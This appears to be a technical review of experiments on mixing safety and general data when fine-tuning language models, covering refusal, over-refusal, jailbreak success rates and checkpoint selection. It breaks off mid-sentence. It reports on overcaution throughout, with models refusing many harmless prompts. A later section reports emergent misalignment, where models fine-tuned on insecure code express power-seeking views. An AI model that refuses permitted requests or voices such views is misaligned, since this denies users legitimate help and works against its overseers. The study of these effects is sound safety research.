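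The over-refusal test has to be large enough to detect differences between runs. With 50 prompts, it would usually miss a real difference of 10 percentage points between two models, so the full XSTest is a better choice. Training is practical for models of ordinary research size. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues made 270 DPO training runs in a combined time of about 45 hours, while the safety evaluations took more than 1,000 hours.

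## Experiments that vary the share of safety data in the mix

Developers often train on a mix of safety examples and ordinary ones, so they have to choose the ratio between them as well as how many safety examples to use. Experiments that vary the ratio mostly agree that a larger share of harmless data makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests, and usually makes it somewhat less safe. The size of both effects depends on the harmless examples, especially on whether they resemble the harmful ones.

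### Why the share can matter apart from the count

With a mix ratio of $m$, the average gradient in a training step is roughly

$$\bar g = m\, g_{\text{safety}} + (1-m)\, g_{\text{general}}.$$

Training on the safety examples makes refusal more probable, including on some prompts the model should answer. The general examples have ordinary answers as their targets, so their gradients counteract this increase on ordinary requests.

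To see where this balance would settle, suppose the model can only refuse or answer, and can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If refusals make up a share $m$ of the mix and the model refuses with probability $p$, its average loss is $-m\log p-(1-m)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=m$. A mix with 10% refusals would push the model toward refusing 10% of all prompts, whether the mix had 100 refusals or 100,000. The number of refusals and the number of training steps would only affect how close the model gets to that rate.

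Real models can of course tell many prompts apart, but the same calculation applies to any group of prompts that they don't separate. For prompts that share a surface feature $f$, such as a role-play framing or the word "kill", the best refusal probability is

$$p_f=\frac{h_f}{h_f+b_f},$$

where $h_f$ is the number of training examples with that feature that end in a refusal, and $b_f$ the number that end in an answer. Take 1,000 refusals, all of role-play prompts, and 9,000 general examples with no role-play among them. The mix ratio is 10%, but $p_f$ for role-play is 100%. Another 9,000 general examples would nearly halve the mix ratio and leave $p_f$ where it was. Adding 1,000 harmless role-play prompts with helpful answers hardly changes the mix ratio (it falls to 9.1%), but it lowers $p_f$ to 50%. The model can then reduce its loss further only by looking past the role-play to what the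 prompt asks for.

Ordinary harmless examples can keep a model from learning to refuse everything, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can teach it where refusal should end.

### Adding general data to a fixed set of refusals

The simplest experiment keeps the safety examples fixed and adds general ones. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 4,000 harmful requests with safe responses and added 4,000, 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 or 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, so the share of safety data fell from 50% to about 17%. They trained all the weights of two models that already had safety training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. As the general data increased, the models lost less of their general ability but also gained less safety.

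If every model trained for the same number of epochs, each saw the 4,000 refusals equally often, so the weaker safety gains can't be due to seeing fewer refusals. They could be due to the lower share of refusals in each batch or to the extra training, since the largest mix takes three times as many steps as the smallest and ordinary fine-tuning can erode safety. Training on the OpenOrca examples alone would show how much erosion to expect.

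Mou and colleagues give exact figures for training with no general data and with 12,000 general examples, the middle of that range. The table shows the success rate of jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The last column shows the results of training with LoRA on the safety data alone.

| Model and test | Before | Safety data only | With 12,000 general | LoRA, safety data only |
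|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreaks | 40.05% | 0.05% | 16.25% | 7.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 70.43% | 67.22% | 68.84% | 69.47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks | 18.30% | 0.05% | 15.30% | 0.45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 54.48% | 9.34% | 63.41% | 53.49% |
| Mistral-7B, jailbreaks | 56.70% | 0.00% | 29.35% | 7.15% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 56.81% | 6.25% | 55.50% | 53.36% |

A model that guessed on MMLU's four-option questions would get about 25%, so forgotten knowledge can't explain scores of 9% and 6%. Such low scores suggest that the models mostly didn't pick an option. Mou and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that these models often refused benign instructions. With general data in the mix, both scores recovered completely or almost completely.

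How much the general data weakened safety depended heavily on the test. Adding it removed nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's improvement on WildJailbreak, but jailbreaks from two other benchmarks, SG-Bench and SaladBench, succeeded only about 3% of the time, down from 11% and 25% before training. With DPO, where the general data was 12,000 pairs of helpful and less helpful responses, training on the mix left Llama-3.1-8B slightly more vulnerable to WildJailbreak than before any training, with the success rate rising from 18.30% to 21.15%.

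The choice of general data also affects both safety and general ability. Mou and colleagues compared OpenOrca with LIMA and UltraChat. The mix with LIMA gave the largest safety gain and the largest loss of general ability, while the mix with OpenOrca gave the smallest of both. LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, so these differences may also be due to the share of safety data in the mix.

The last column shows that LoRA models trained on refusals alone kept nearly all of their MMLU scores. Mou and colleagues conclude that with LoRA one can leave out the general data and avoid searching for the right ratio. The table supports this for exam questions, but those rarely look harmful. Another LoRA experiment, described below, had a very different result for harmless prompts that look harmful.

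### The Manacá experiments

A project in Brazil discovered the effect of the safety-data share by accident and then tested it. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the safety training of a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model that had refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests before this training. The mix combined refusals, helpful answers to benign requests that a cautious model might decline, and general data.

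Refusals were first generated from 50 harmful prompts. Raising this to 465 prompts gave 1,539 refusals, while the general data stayed at 200 examples. The general data's share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. The number of refusals and the number of training steps also rose, so the increase in over-refusal can't be attributed to the share alone. Two more versions followed.

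| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| 3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| 4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The tests were so small that a single prompt changes the result by 6 percentage points on the harmful set and 3 on the harmless set. The fall from 17 refusals to 8 between versions 2 and 3 is probably real, but the differences on harmful prompts could easily be due to chance.

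Menezes and colleagues then ran a controlled version. They fixed the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, and trained six models with general data making up 10% to 60% of the mix. Five of the six are below. (The numbers of general examples follow from the shares, and the 5 refusals at 30% follow from a combined score in the study.)

| General share | General examples | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
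|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 200 | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 30% | about 780 | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 |
| 40% | about 1,210 | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | about 1,820 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | about 2,730 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Over-refusal clearly falls as the share of general data rises from 10% to 50%. It rises again at 60%, which Menezes and colleagues see as a turning point, and they recommend a general share of 40%. But the rise is only two prompts. Version 4, which had almost the same mix as the 50% model, also differed from it by two prompts in over-refusal, so a gap of this size can appear between nearly identical mixes. The researchers call the turning point exploratory and note that they used one run per share. The experiment is good evidence that 10% general data was too little for this model, but it doesn't show whether 40% is better than 60%.

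The team later tested version 4 on larger sets. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones, with a 95% confidence interval for over-refusal of 5.8% to 14.3%. That interval alone covers the 40% and 60% results.

### A small share of safety data in other training

When the aim is to protect existing safety, researchers usually add a small amount of safety data to a much larger task dataset. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three safety-trained models on seven tasks, including the GSM8K mathematics problems, and mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. Their main comparison used one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 72 for the 7,168 mathematics problems. The table gives the unsafe-response rate after training on GSM8K, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts.

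| Model | No safety data | Aegis, random | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 30.96% | 5.37% | 67.68% | 18.66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.63% | 13.46% | 28.45% | 8.26% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.27% | 27.85% | 90.13% | 63.79% |

At the same tiny share, one dataset made Llama-3-8B much safer, while BeaverTails more than doubled its unsafe-response rate, probably because BeaverTails contains many unsafe responses. People labelled its answers as safe or unsafe, and a random sample includes both kinds. Zhang and colleagues show a low-ranked "safety" example in which someone asks how to slip an insect into another person's food, and the response begins to help. These 72 examples are the only harmful prompts in the training data, so $p_f$ depends on how many of them end in a refusal. The thousands of mathematics problems barely counteract the examples' effect,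 because they look nothing like harmful prompts.

The "selected" column uses the method Zhang and colleagues propose. They consider only refusals of harmful instructions and compare each one with the model's own response. They then keep the examples where the model's internal activations show the largest gap in refusal between the two. Part of the improvement over random BeaverTails data may therefore come just from leaving out the bad answers.

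Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data during GSM8K training and measured over-refusal on XSTest. In general, the safer models refused more harmless prompts. With randomly chosen BeaverTails data, safety got worse as the share rose, as one would expect if many of the responses comply with harmful requests. With Aegis, a few examples greatly reduced unsafe responses, but in some cases adding more raised them again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the specific risks in the sample. They don't test this, and because the reversal appears only in some cases, it could also be noise.

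Unlike Mou and colleagues and the Manacá team, Zhang and colleagues kept the other data fixed and varied the amount of safety data, so in their experiment a larger share also means more safety examples.

### Harmless examples that look harmful

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* has the clearest test of look-alikes, which are harmless prompts with the same role-play and hypothetical framings as jailbreak prompts. The study trained two Llama models, of 8 and 3 billion parameters, on about 1,200 jailbreak prompts each, paired with safe responses. It then repeated the training with one look-alike, paired with a helpful answer, after every jailbreak prompt. The jailbreak prompts and their order stayed the same, so the mixed runs differ only by the added look-alikes, which make up half the data.

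The jailbreak prompts were either a random half of a pool or the hardest half, meaning the prompts that the original model most often answered harmfully. The table shows results on new prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Model and prompts | Unsafe responses: before, jailbreaks only, mixed | Look-alikes refused: before, jailbreaks only, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, hardest half | 11.5%, 2.1%, 5.1% | 22.4%, 83.8%, 49.0% |
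| 8B, random half | 11.5%, 3.1%, 7.9% | 22.4%, 78.6%, 30.0% |
| 3B, hardest half | 20.1%, 1.1%, 3.4% | 14.3%, 90.0%, 66.2% |
| 3B, random half | 20.1%, 0.9%, 6.8% | 14.3%, 91.4%, 52.4% |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the models refuse most harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Refusals of harmless prompts with no jailbreak framing also rose, from about 5% to between 32% and 55%. The training used LoRA and only safety data, a combination that Mou and colleagues found nearly free of side effects, but their tests of general ability would probably have missed much of this damage.

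Adding the look-alikes recovered between 31% and 86% of the lost compliance but raised unsafe responses by 2.3 to 5.9 percentage points. The recovery was largest for the 8B model with random jailbreak prompts and smallest for the 3B model with the hardest jailbreak prompts. In every case the model was safer than before training but still refused more look-alikes. On plain harmless prompts, refusals fell to between 14% and 19%.

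Longer training is unlikely to explain the recovery, even though the mixed runs took twice as many steps. The study's control models trained for just as long on ordinary harmless prompts, and their refusals of look-alikes rose slightly or stayed about the same.

A different experiment, in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), holds the length of training constant. It starts with a Llama-3.1-8B model that has had instruction training but no safety training, and trains it separately on three sets of 2,400 examples. One set has only harmful prompts, one has only harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and one has 1,200 of each. The table averages several benchmarks of each kind.

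| 2,400 examples | Unsafe-response rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half and half | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing half of the harmful prompts with look-alikes halved over-refusal and raised the unsafe-response rate by about 2 points. Replacing the other half reduced over-refusal much less and lowered safety by 23 points. The half-and-half mix is clearly the best of the three, but because only three mixes were tested, the best ratio could be anywhere in a wide range around it. The total number of prompts is fixed, so the number of harmful prompts falls with their share.

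Look-alikes seem to help mostly with similar harmless prompts. Li and colleagues wrote their look-alikes using a procedure inspired by FalseReject, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They compared this set with 2,400 random examples from WildJailbreak, which also includes harmless prompts.

| Model and training data | XSTest refused | FalseReject refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues' set | 34.8% | 10.5% |
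| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak sample | 12.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Li and colleagues' set | 18.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WildJailbreak sample | 8.8% | 53.5% |

In both models, each dataset does well on one test and badly on the other. Whether a given share of harmless data is enough therefore depends on which harmless prompts are used to test the model. A developer who tunes the ratio against XSTest alone could end up with a model that refuses half of the prompts in FalseReject.

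It remains unclear how much better look-alikes are than ordinary harmless prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness* argues that ordinary prompts wouldn't help much, because over-refusal mainly affects prompts that look like jailbreaks, but it has no run that mixes jailbreaks with ordinary prompts. The Manacá results suggest that both kinds help. General data reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 17 to 8, and adding more helpful answers, including extra copies of examples about people in crisis, then reduced them to 4. A direct comparison would add 1,000 ordinary examples to a fixed set of refusals in one run and 1,000 look-alikes to the same set in another.

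### Separating the proportion from the count

A one-variable experiment can't show whether a model responds to the proportion of safety data or to the number of safety examples, because changing either one also changes the other or the size of the dataset. A factorial design addresses this by combining every level of one quantity with every level of the other. The smallest version needs four models, for example with 500 or 2,000 safety examples at a share of 10% or 50%.

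| | Share of 10% | Share of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 safety examples | 4,500 general | 500 general |
| 2,000 safety examples | 18,000 general | 2,000 general |

Comparing the two rows within a column gives the effect of the count at a fixed share, and comparing the two columns within a row gives the effect of the share at a fixed count. If the effect of the share differs between the rows, count and share interact, and no single ratio is best for every amount of data.

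Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment to choose their mix. They combined each of three amounts of harmful prompts with each of five amounts of look-alikes. Each cell below gives the unsafe-response rate on 2,000 harmful prompts, then the over-refusal rate on 500 look-alikes. The first column comes from an earlier series that used only harmful prompts.

| Harmful prompts | No look-alikes | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
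|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00%, 13.0% | 1.90%, 3.2% | 1.95%, 2.0% | 1.55%, 2.2% | 1.60%, 1.2% | 1.50%, 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85%, 12.0% | 1.45%, 4.0% | 1.45%, 2.8% | 1.10%, 2.8% | 1.10%, 1.4% | 1.20%, 1.8% |
| 1,400 | 0.80%, 12.2% | 1.15%, 5.0% | 1.10%, 2.4% | 1.10%, 4.2% | 1.10%, 2.0% | 1.05%, 1.6% |

Most of the reduction in over-refusal comes from the first 600 look-alikes, which cut it from 12–13% to 3–5%, while the unsafe-response rate rises by 0.35 to 0.9 points. Further look-alikes reduce over-refusal more slowly, and the unsafe-response rate stops rising. In all three rows it is slightly lower with 1,400 look-alikes than with 600. If dilution alone weakened safety, the rate should have kept rising.

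Li and colleagues used the grid to pick 1,200 of each, but it also helps show whether over-refusal depends on the proportion of harmful prompts or their number. Over-refusal follows the proportion quite closely. It is between 1.0% and 2.2% in the six mixes where harmful prompts make up half of the data or less, and between 2.4% and 5.0% in the four where they make up more than 60%. Along the grid's diagonal, where harmful prompts are exactly half of the data, over-refusal shows no upward trend as their number rises from 1,000 to 1,400 (2.2%, 1.4% and 1.6%).

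The unsafe-response rate follows the number of harmful prompts rather than their proportion. It is 1.50% to 1.95% with 1,000 harmful prompts, 1.10% to 1.45% with 1,200, and 1.05% to 1.15% with 1,400. At nearly the same proportion, about 55%, the rate is 1.95% with 1,000 harmful prompts and 1.10% with 1,200.

The preceding series also fits this pattern. Li and colleagues used only harmful prompts, so the proportion stayed at 100% as they raised the number of prompts from 600 to 1,800. The unsafe-response rate fell from 2.75% to 0.70%, while over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. The simplified model predicts roughly this result for over-refusal, since in that model the proportion sets the level and the count matters little.

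The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on one model, a narrow range of counts and small differences. On 500 prompts, one percentage point of over-refusal is five prompts. Larger mixes also take more steps, so training length varies too. The pattern can't hold at every dose, because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept the proportion constant by training on safety data alone, and Llama-3.1-70B still began to over-refuse heavily after 2,000 pairs.

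The low over-refusal in the grid also didn't carry over to XSTest. The grid model trained on the chosen mix refused 1.4% of the look-alikes, but the final model, trained on the same mix, refused 34.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. Li and colleagues made the grid's look-alikes from the same source and with the same procedure as the training examples, which made the test easy for these models. The final model also used a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the 0.000001 chosen in the grid search. A higher learning rate can make the same mix act as a stronger dose, so the best ratio at one learning rate may not be the best at another.

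## Experiments that follow one training run from checkpoint to checkpoint

Researchers can also vary the dose within a single training run by saving checkpoints at regular intervals and testing each one. The data and other training settings stay fixed, so the results show how refusal, over-refusal and harm change as training goes on, and these changes can be large. In the most detailed study of this kind, a model trained on refusals and some harmless data made few needless refusals after twelve epochs, but its unsafe-response rate was not far below that of the untrained model.

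### What one run can't separate

Following one run takes little compute. Its checkpoints share the same starting point, data order and random seed, so neighbouring checkpoints differ less by chance than separately trained models do. However, twelve checkpoints from one run are not twelve independent results, because a chance effect early in training can persist to the last checkpoint.

The learning rate usually changes during the run too. López-Ávila and colleagues raise it to a peak over the first tenth of training, then lower it along a cosine curve. For a run of 12 epochs, the learning rate after $t$ epochs is

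$$\eta(t)=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-1.2)}{10.8}\right)\qquad\text{for } 1.2\le t\le 12.$$

The learning rate is at 84% of its peak after epoch 4, at 30% after epoch 8, and at zero at the end. Of the learning rate summed over all steps, 54% falls in the first four epochs and only 7% in the last four. A curve may therefore go flat after epoch 8 only because the model has almost stopped changing.

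For the same reason, the epoch-4 checkpoint of a 12-epoch run differs from a model trained for only four epochs. The shorter run would complete the whole learning-rate schedule in a third of the time, and its summed learning rate would be about 40% lower than that of the long run's first four epochs. A developer who reads "epoch 4 was best" off a long run and then trains for four epochs is using an untested dose. Researchers can separate the effect of the schedule from that of the number of steps by holding the learning rate constant, or by training a separate model with a complete schedule for each length.

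Repetition is harder to remove because every step after the first epoch shows the model examples it has already seen, so the number of repeats increases with the number of steps.

### Twelve epochs of political refusals

López-Ávila and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of the 12 epochs in which they trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation. They produced the refusals by adding a refusal instruction to each harmful prompt and recording Qwen3-8B's own response. One attempt per prompt gave 32,405 refusals. In another version, they retried the failed prompts with stronger instructions and got 40,401.

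Some runs used only refusals, and others added harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B itself wrote the answers to one set of 4,954 harmless prompts, and a classifier checked those answers for refusals. The table compares a run on the larger refusal set alone with a run on the smaller refusal set plus these harmless prompts, which made up 13% of its data. The epoch-12 values are averages over two random seeds.

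| Model | Unsafe-response rate | Over-refusal on XSTest | Political requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.26% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Refusals only, epoch 4 | 0.14% | 74.0% | 84.8% |
| Refusals only, epoch 12 | 0.21% | 70.0% | 83.6% |
| With harmless data, epoch 12 | 20.56% | 3.0% | 76.0% |

Judged by refusals alone, the model had changed almost completely by epoch 4, and eight more epochs made little difference. Choosing between the checkpoints at epochs 4 and 12 would not help much, since both refuse most of XSTest's safe prompts.

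When the training data included harmless examples, over-refusal had fallen to 5.2% by epoch 4 and was about 3% at epoch 12. The final model still refused three quarters of the political requests, but it gave unsafe responses to a fifth of the prompts in the broader benchmarks, which cover harms such as weapons and fraud. This run reduced unsafe responses by less than a quarter as much as the refusal-only run had.

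The two runs used different refusals as well as different harmless data, but the refusals are unlikely to explain the gap. Across five runs trained only on refusals, the unsafe-response rate differed by an average of only about half a percentage point between a run's best and worst epochs. In 22 runs that added general harmless data or harmless prompts with dangerous-looking words, the difference was nearly 11 points. López-Ávila and colleagues report that later checkpoints in such runs can over-refuse less but give harmful responses more often, although not every run changes steadily in that direction.

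Repeating three of the recipes with a second seed gives an idea of the noise. At epoch 12, the two refusal-only models refused about 68% and 72% of the safe XSTest prompts, and the two models trained with harmless data responded unsafely roughly 20% and 21% of the time. Across all epochs, the largest gap between seeds was 8 percentage points for over-refusal on XSTest and 2.3 for unsafe responses.

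By that standard, the drop in over-refusal from 74% to 70% could be chance. So could the drop from 5.2% to 3%, which amounts to five or six prompts. The difference between unsafe-response rates of 20.56% and 0.21% is far larger than the noise, and 20.56% is also below the untrained model's 26.26% by more than any gap between seeds. Two seeds are too few for a firm estimate of the variation, a limitation noted in the study.

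XSTest also overstates the mixed recipe's precision. The researchers wrote pairs of political prompts on the same subject, one asking for persuasion or propaganda and the other for facts. At epoch 12, the model trained with harmless data refused 31% of the factual questions, ten times its rate on XSTest. Another run added about 5,000 factual political questions to its training data, along with general harmless prompts answered by a different model. It refused 1.8% of the factual questions and 9% of XSTest, and its unsafe-response rate was 19%. Someone choosing a checkpoint by XSTest alone would have picked the first run, which would be worse for a civics tutor because it refused far more factual political questions.

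### Why later epochs may undo safety

The loss function suggests an explanation. Up to weights for the number of tokens, training with harmless data minimizes

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in H}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;\sum_{x\in B}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $H$ contains the harmful political prompts with their refusals, $B$ contains the harmless prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the untrained model. The first sum rewards refusing. The second penalizes any change in how the model responds to harmless prompts.

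López-Ávila and colleagues did not test the mechanism, so this explanation is inferred from the formula and the results. At the first step, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_0$, so the KL term is at its minimum of zero and has no gradient, and only the refusal loss moves the model. Refusal then spreads well beyond politics, as the refusal-only runs show, and the KL term grows and starts to pull the model back toward $\pi_0$. Once the model reliably refuses the training prompts, the refusal loss can fall only a little further, while the KL term can still fall a long way.

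The model can lower both sums by learning to distinguish political manipulation from everything else. Requests about weapons or fraud appear in neither $H$ nor $B$. If the model comes to treat them as part of "everything else", it responds to them as the untrained model did, and the untrained model gave unsafe responses 26% of the time. On this account, the early gain in general safety was a side effect of imprecise refusal, and it disappeared as further training made refusals more precise.

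Several results fit this account. In the runs with broader harmless data, the unsafe-response rate and the refusal rate on the same harmful prompts had an average correlation of about −0.99 across epochs, so unsafe responses became more common as refusals fell. Refusal of political requests, which the training data directly rewards, stayed high. The content of $B$ also seems to matter, as this account predicts. In three runs where the only harmless data were factual political questions, the unsafe-response rate changed by only 0.7 points on average. Training on those questions does not push the model back towards its old behaviour outside politics.

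Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ended in a similar state. It gave unsafe responses 58.3% of the time before training and 45.5% of the time after 12 epochs of training on refusals and general harmless data.

One could test this account directly by adding a few hundred refusals of non-political harmful requests to $H$. If the account is right, the unsafe-response rate should then stay low in later epochs, because the training data would now include refusals of such requests. If the rate still rose, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps memorization of the political refusals.

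### The best epoch depends on the measure

In these runs, longer training could make a model less safe, but ordinary fine-tuning can show the opposite pattern. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on five harmless datasets that contained no safety data. They trained each model on each dataset for five epochs, using four LoRA settings, and tested every checkpoint on 1,840 harmful prompts.

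Averaged over the LoRA settings, the share of harmful responses generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell. By epoch 5, both 8-billion-parameter models were close to their starting rates. A developer who stopped early to protect safety would often have kept one of the worst checkpoints. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know what causes the recovery. They lowered the learning rate steadily over the run, so it is hard to tell whether more steps or smaller ones caused it.

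LlamaGuard-3 classified each response as harmful or not, and a classifier from the SORRY-Bench benchmark determined whether it complied with the request. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between epochs 1 and 5 while compliance rose overall, so the last epoch looks safest when measured by harmfulness, but an early epoch does when measured by compliance.

Both judgments can be correct, but a small model may also comply so badly that its answer is useless, and the harm judge then passes it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that poor coherence partly explains the disagreement, since the two measures agreed better in larger models. A developer who wants the model to decline should probably trust the compliance score more here. One who cares only about dangerous content has reason to prefer the harm score, provided someone reads a sample of the responses.

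Incoherence can also lead a judge to mark harmless replies as unsafe. After training on ARC (multiple-choice science questions) or BoolQ, some models answered every prompt in the format of their training data. When a prompt described a murder and asked for help destroying the evidence, one model replied "FALSE", and LlamaGuard-3 marked the reply as unsafe. When Qwen3-4B was trained on ARC, its harm rate rose from 27.0% before training to 48.7% at the checkpoint with the best accuracy. Much of that increase probably comes from judging errors. The study recommends measuring perplexity, a score of how improbable the text looks to another language model, to catch such checkpoints.

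Whether training appears to have restored a model's safety also depends on the test prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on GSM8K, ended epoch 5 with a harm rate well below its starting value on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails.

Choosing checkpoints by different criteria can reverse the conclusion about a method. SafeLoRA edits a LoRA update after training to bring it closer to the direction of the model's original safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked one SafeLoRA checkpoint by task accuracy and another by harm rate, and compared both with the most accurate ordinary LoRA checkpoint. The table gives task accuracy and then harm rate for Llama-3.1-8B, whose harm rate before training was 5.1%.

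| Task | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Science questions | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| ARC | 85.6%, 6.5% | 85.6%, 5.2% | 82.8%, 1.8% |
| BoolQ | 90.8%, 7.8% | 90.7%, 10.0% | 90.4%, 7.1% |

When the SafeLoRA checkpoint is chosen for accuracy, SafeLoRA is safer than LoRA on two tasks and less safe on the other two. When it is chosen for low harm, SafeLoRA is safer on all four, but this comparison favours it because the LoRA checkpoint was not chosen for safety. Choosing for low harm can also greatly reduce accuracy for little gain in safety. On GSM8K, it lowers accuracy by 18 points and the harm rate by only 0.7 points.

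Picking the lowest of many scores also makes the chosen checkpoint look somewhat safer than it is. Each choice in the table is among 20 checkpoints (four LoRA settings times five epochs). If all 20 had a true harm rate of 5% and independent measurement errors, the lowest score would be about 4% on 1,840 prompts. The real bias is smaller because every checkpoint answers the same prompts, so the errors are partly shared. Correcting it would require a fresh set of prompts.

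### Keeping the last epoch, or the lowest validation loss

Many developers simply keep the last checkpoint. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, it generally had the highest task accuracy, so practitioners are most likely to use it. The one merit of this rule is that nobody can tune it on the test results. But the planned length of the run then determines the dose, and developers usually set that length before they know anything about the model's safety. In the Qwen3-8B run with harmless data, the rule would keep a model with an unsafe-response rate of 20.56%.

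Another common rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the average loss on examples set aside from the training data. This guards against overfitting, but it can only detect problems that show up on those set-aside examples. Bianchi and colleagues used this rule with a validation set that contained very few safety examples when the dose was low. In the political runs, a validation set drawn from the training mix would contain political requests and harmless prompts, but no requests about weapons. The validation loss could keep falling while the model went back to answering weapons requests.

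### Stopping before misalignment spreads

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) choose the checkpoint by testing directly for the unwanted side effect. They study emergent misalignment, which other researchers described in 2025. A model trained only on writing insecure code can start to express violent or power-seeking views on unrelated subjects. This is harmful fine-tuning rather than safety fine-tuning, but the developer has the same problem of deciding when to stop in order to get one effect of training without another.

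The study covers GPT-4o and 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each open model was trained with LoRA on 5,400 examples of insecure code for one epoch, about 40 steps. A control copy was trained on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as misaligned when the copy trained on insecure code scores significantly lower than the control.

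Only two open models met this criterion with both random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.06 and 4.42 points lower than its control, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 and 1.21 points lower. Three more models met it with one seed. For these seven cases, the researchers worked backward from the last checkpoint until they found one where the difference was no longer significant ($p \ge 0.05$). The final column shows how much of the total change in code security had occurred by that checkpoint.

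| Model | Latest checkpoint that passed | Coding task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, two seeds | steps 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, two seeds | steps 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | step 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before the rule detected misalignment, and in five of the seven cases they had learned at least 90%. The right step to stop at varies widely, and for Qwen3-235B it was twice as late with one seed as with the other, so a developer can't copy a step number from the paper and would have to test each new run.

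Early stopping works less well when the training task is close to the side effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, and all 12 open models became misaligned on the same benchmark. The latest checkpoints that passed had made only 38.6% of the total progress in training loss on average, none of them reached 90%, and one model had no passing checkpoint. The models seem to learn to give dangerous advice and to express harmful views at the same time. Loss of truthfulness was easier to avoid. Seven models became less truthful, and for four of them a checkpoint with at least 90% of the progress passed. (The study gives this as four of six, leaving out a model for which no checkpoint passed.)

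OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not offer intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. The alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

### Why "no significant difference" is a weak criterion

A difference can miss significance because it is small or because the measurement is noisy, and the rule accepts the checkpoint in both cases. For example, with one seed, Schreiber and Goldstein's final DeepSeek-V3.1-Base model scored 1.34 points lower than its control, which counts as no misalignment because $p = 0.205$. Their final Qwen3-235B model scored only 1.02 points lower, which counts as misalignment because $p < 0.001$.

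The standard error for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, calculated from the difference and its p-value, was about 1.06 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.7 to 3.4, which includes the 3.06-point gap that DeepSeek-V3.1 had with the same seed. The data can't rule out severe misalignment in a model that passes.

That standard error is surprisingly large. With 720 completions in each group, it could not exceed about 0.26 points, even if every score were 0 or 10. The test must have used far fewer completions, probably because the study excluded completions it classified as code. So this model may have passed partly because few of its completions could be scored. Under such a rule, a developer who shortens the safety test will tend to approve later checkpoints.

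A better rule puts the burden of proof on the checkpoint. The developer sets the largest acceptable loss $\delta$ beforehand and keeps a checkpoint only if

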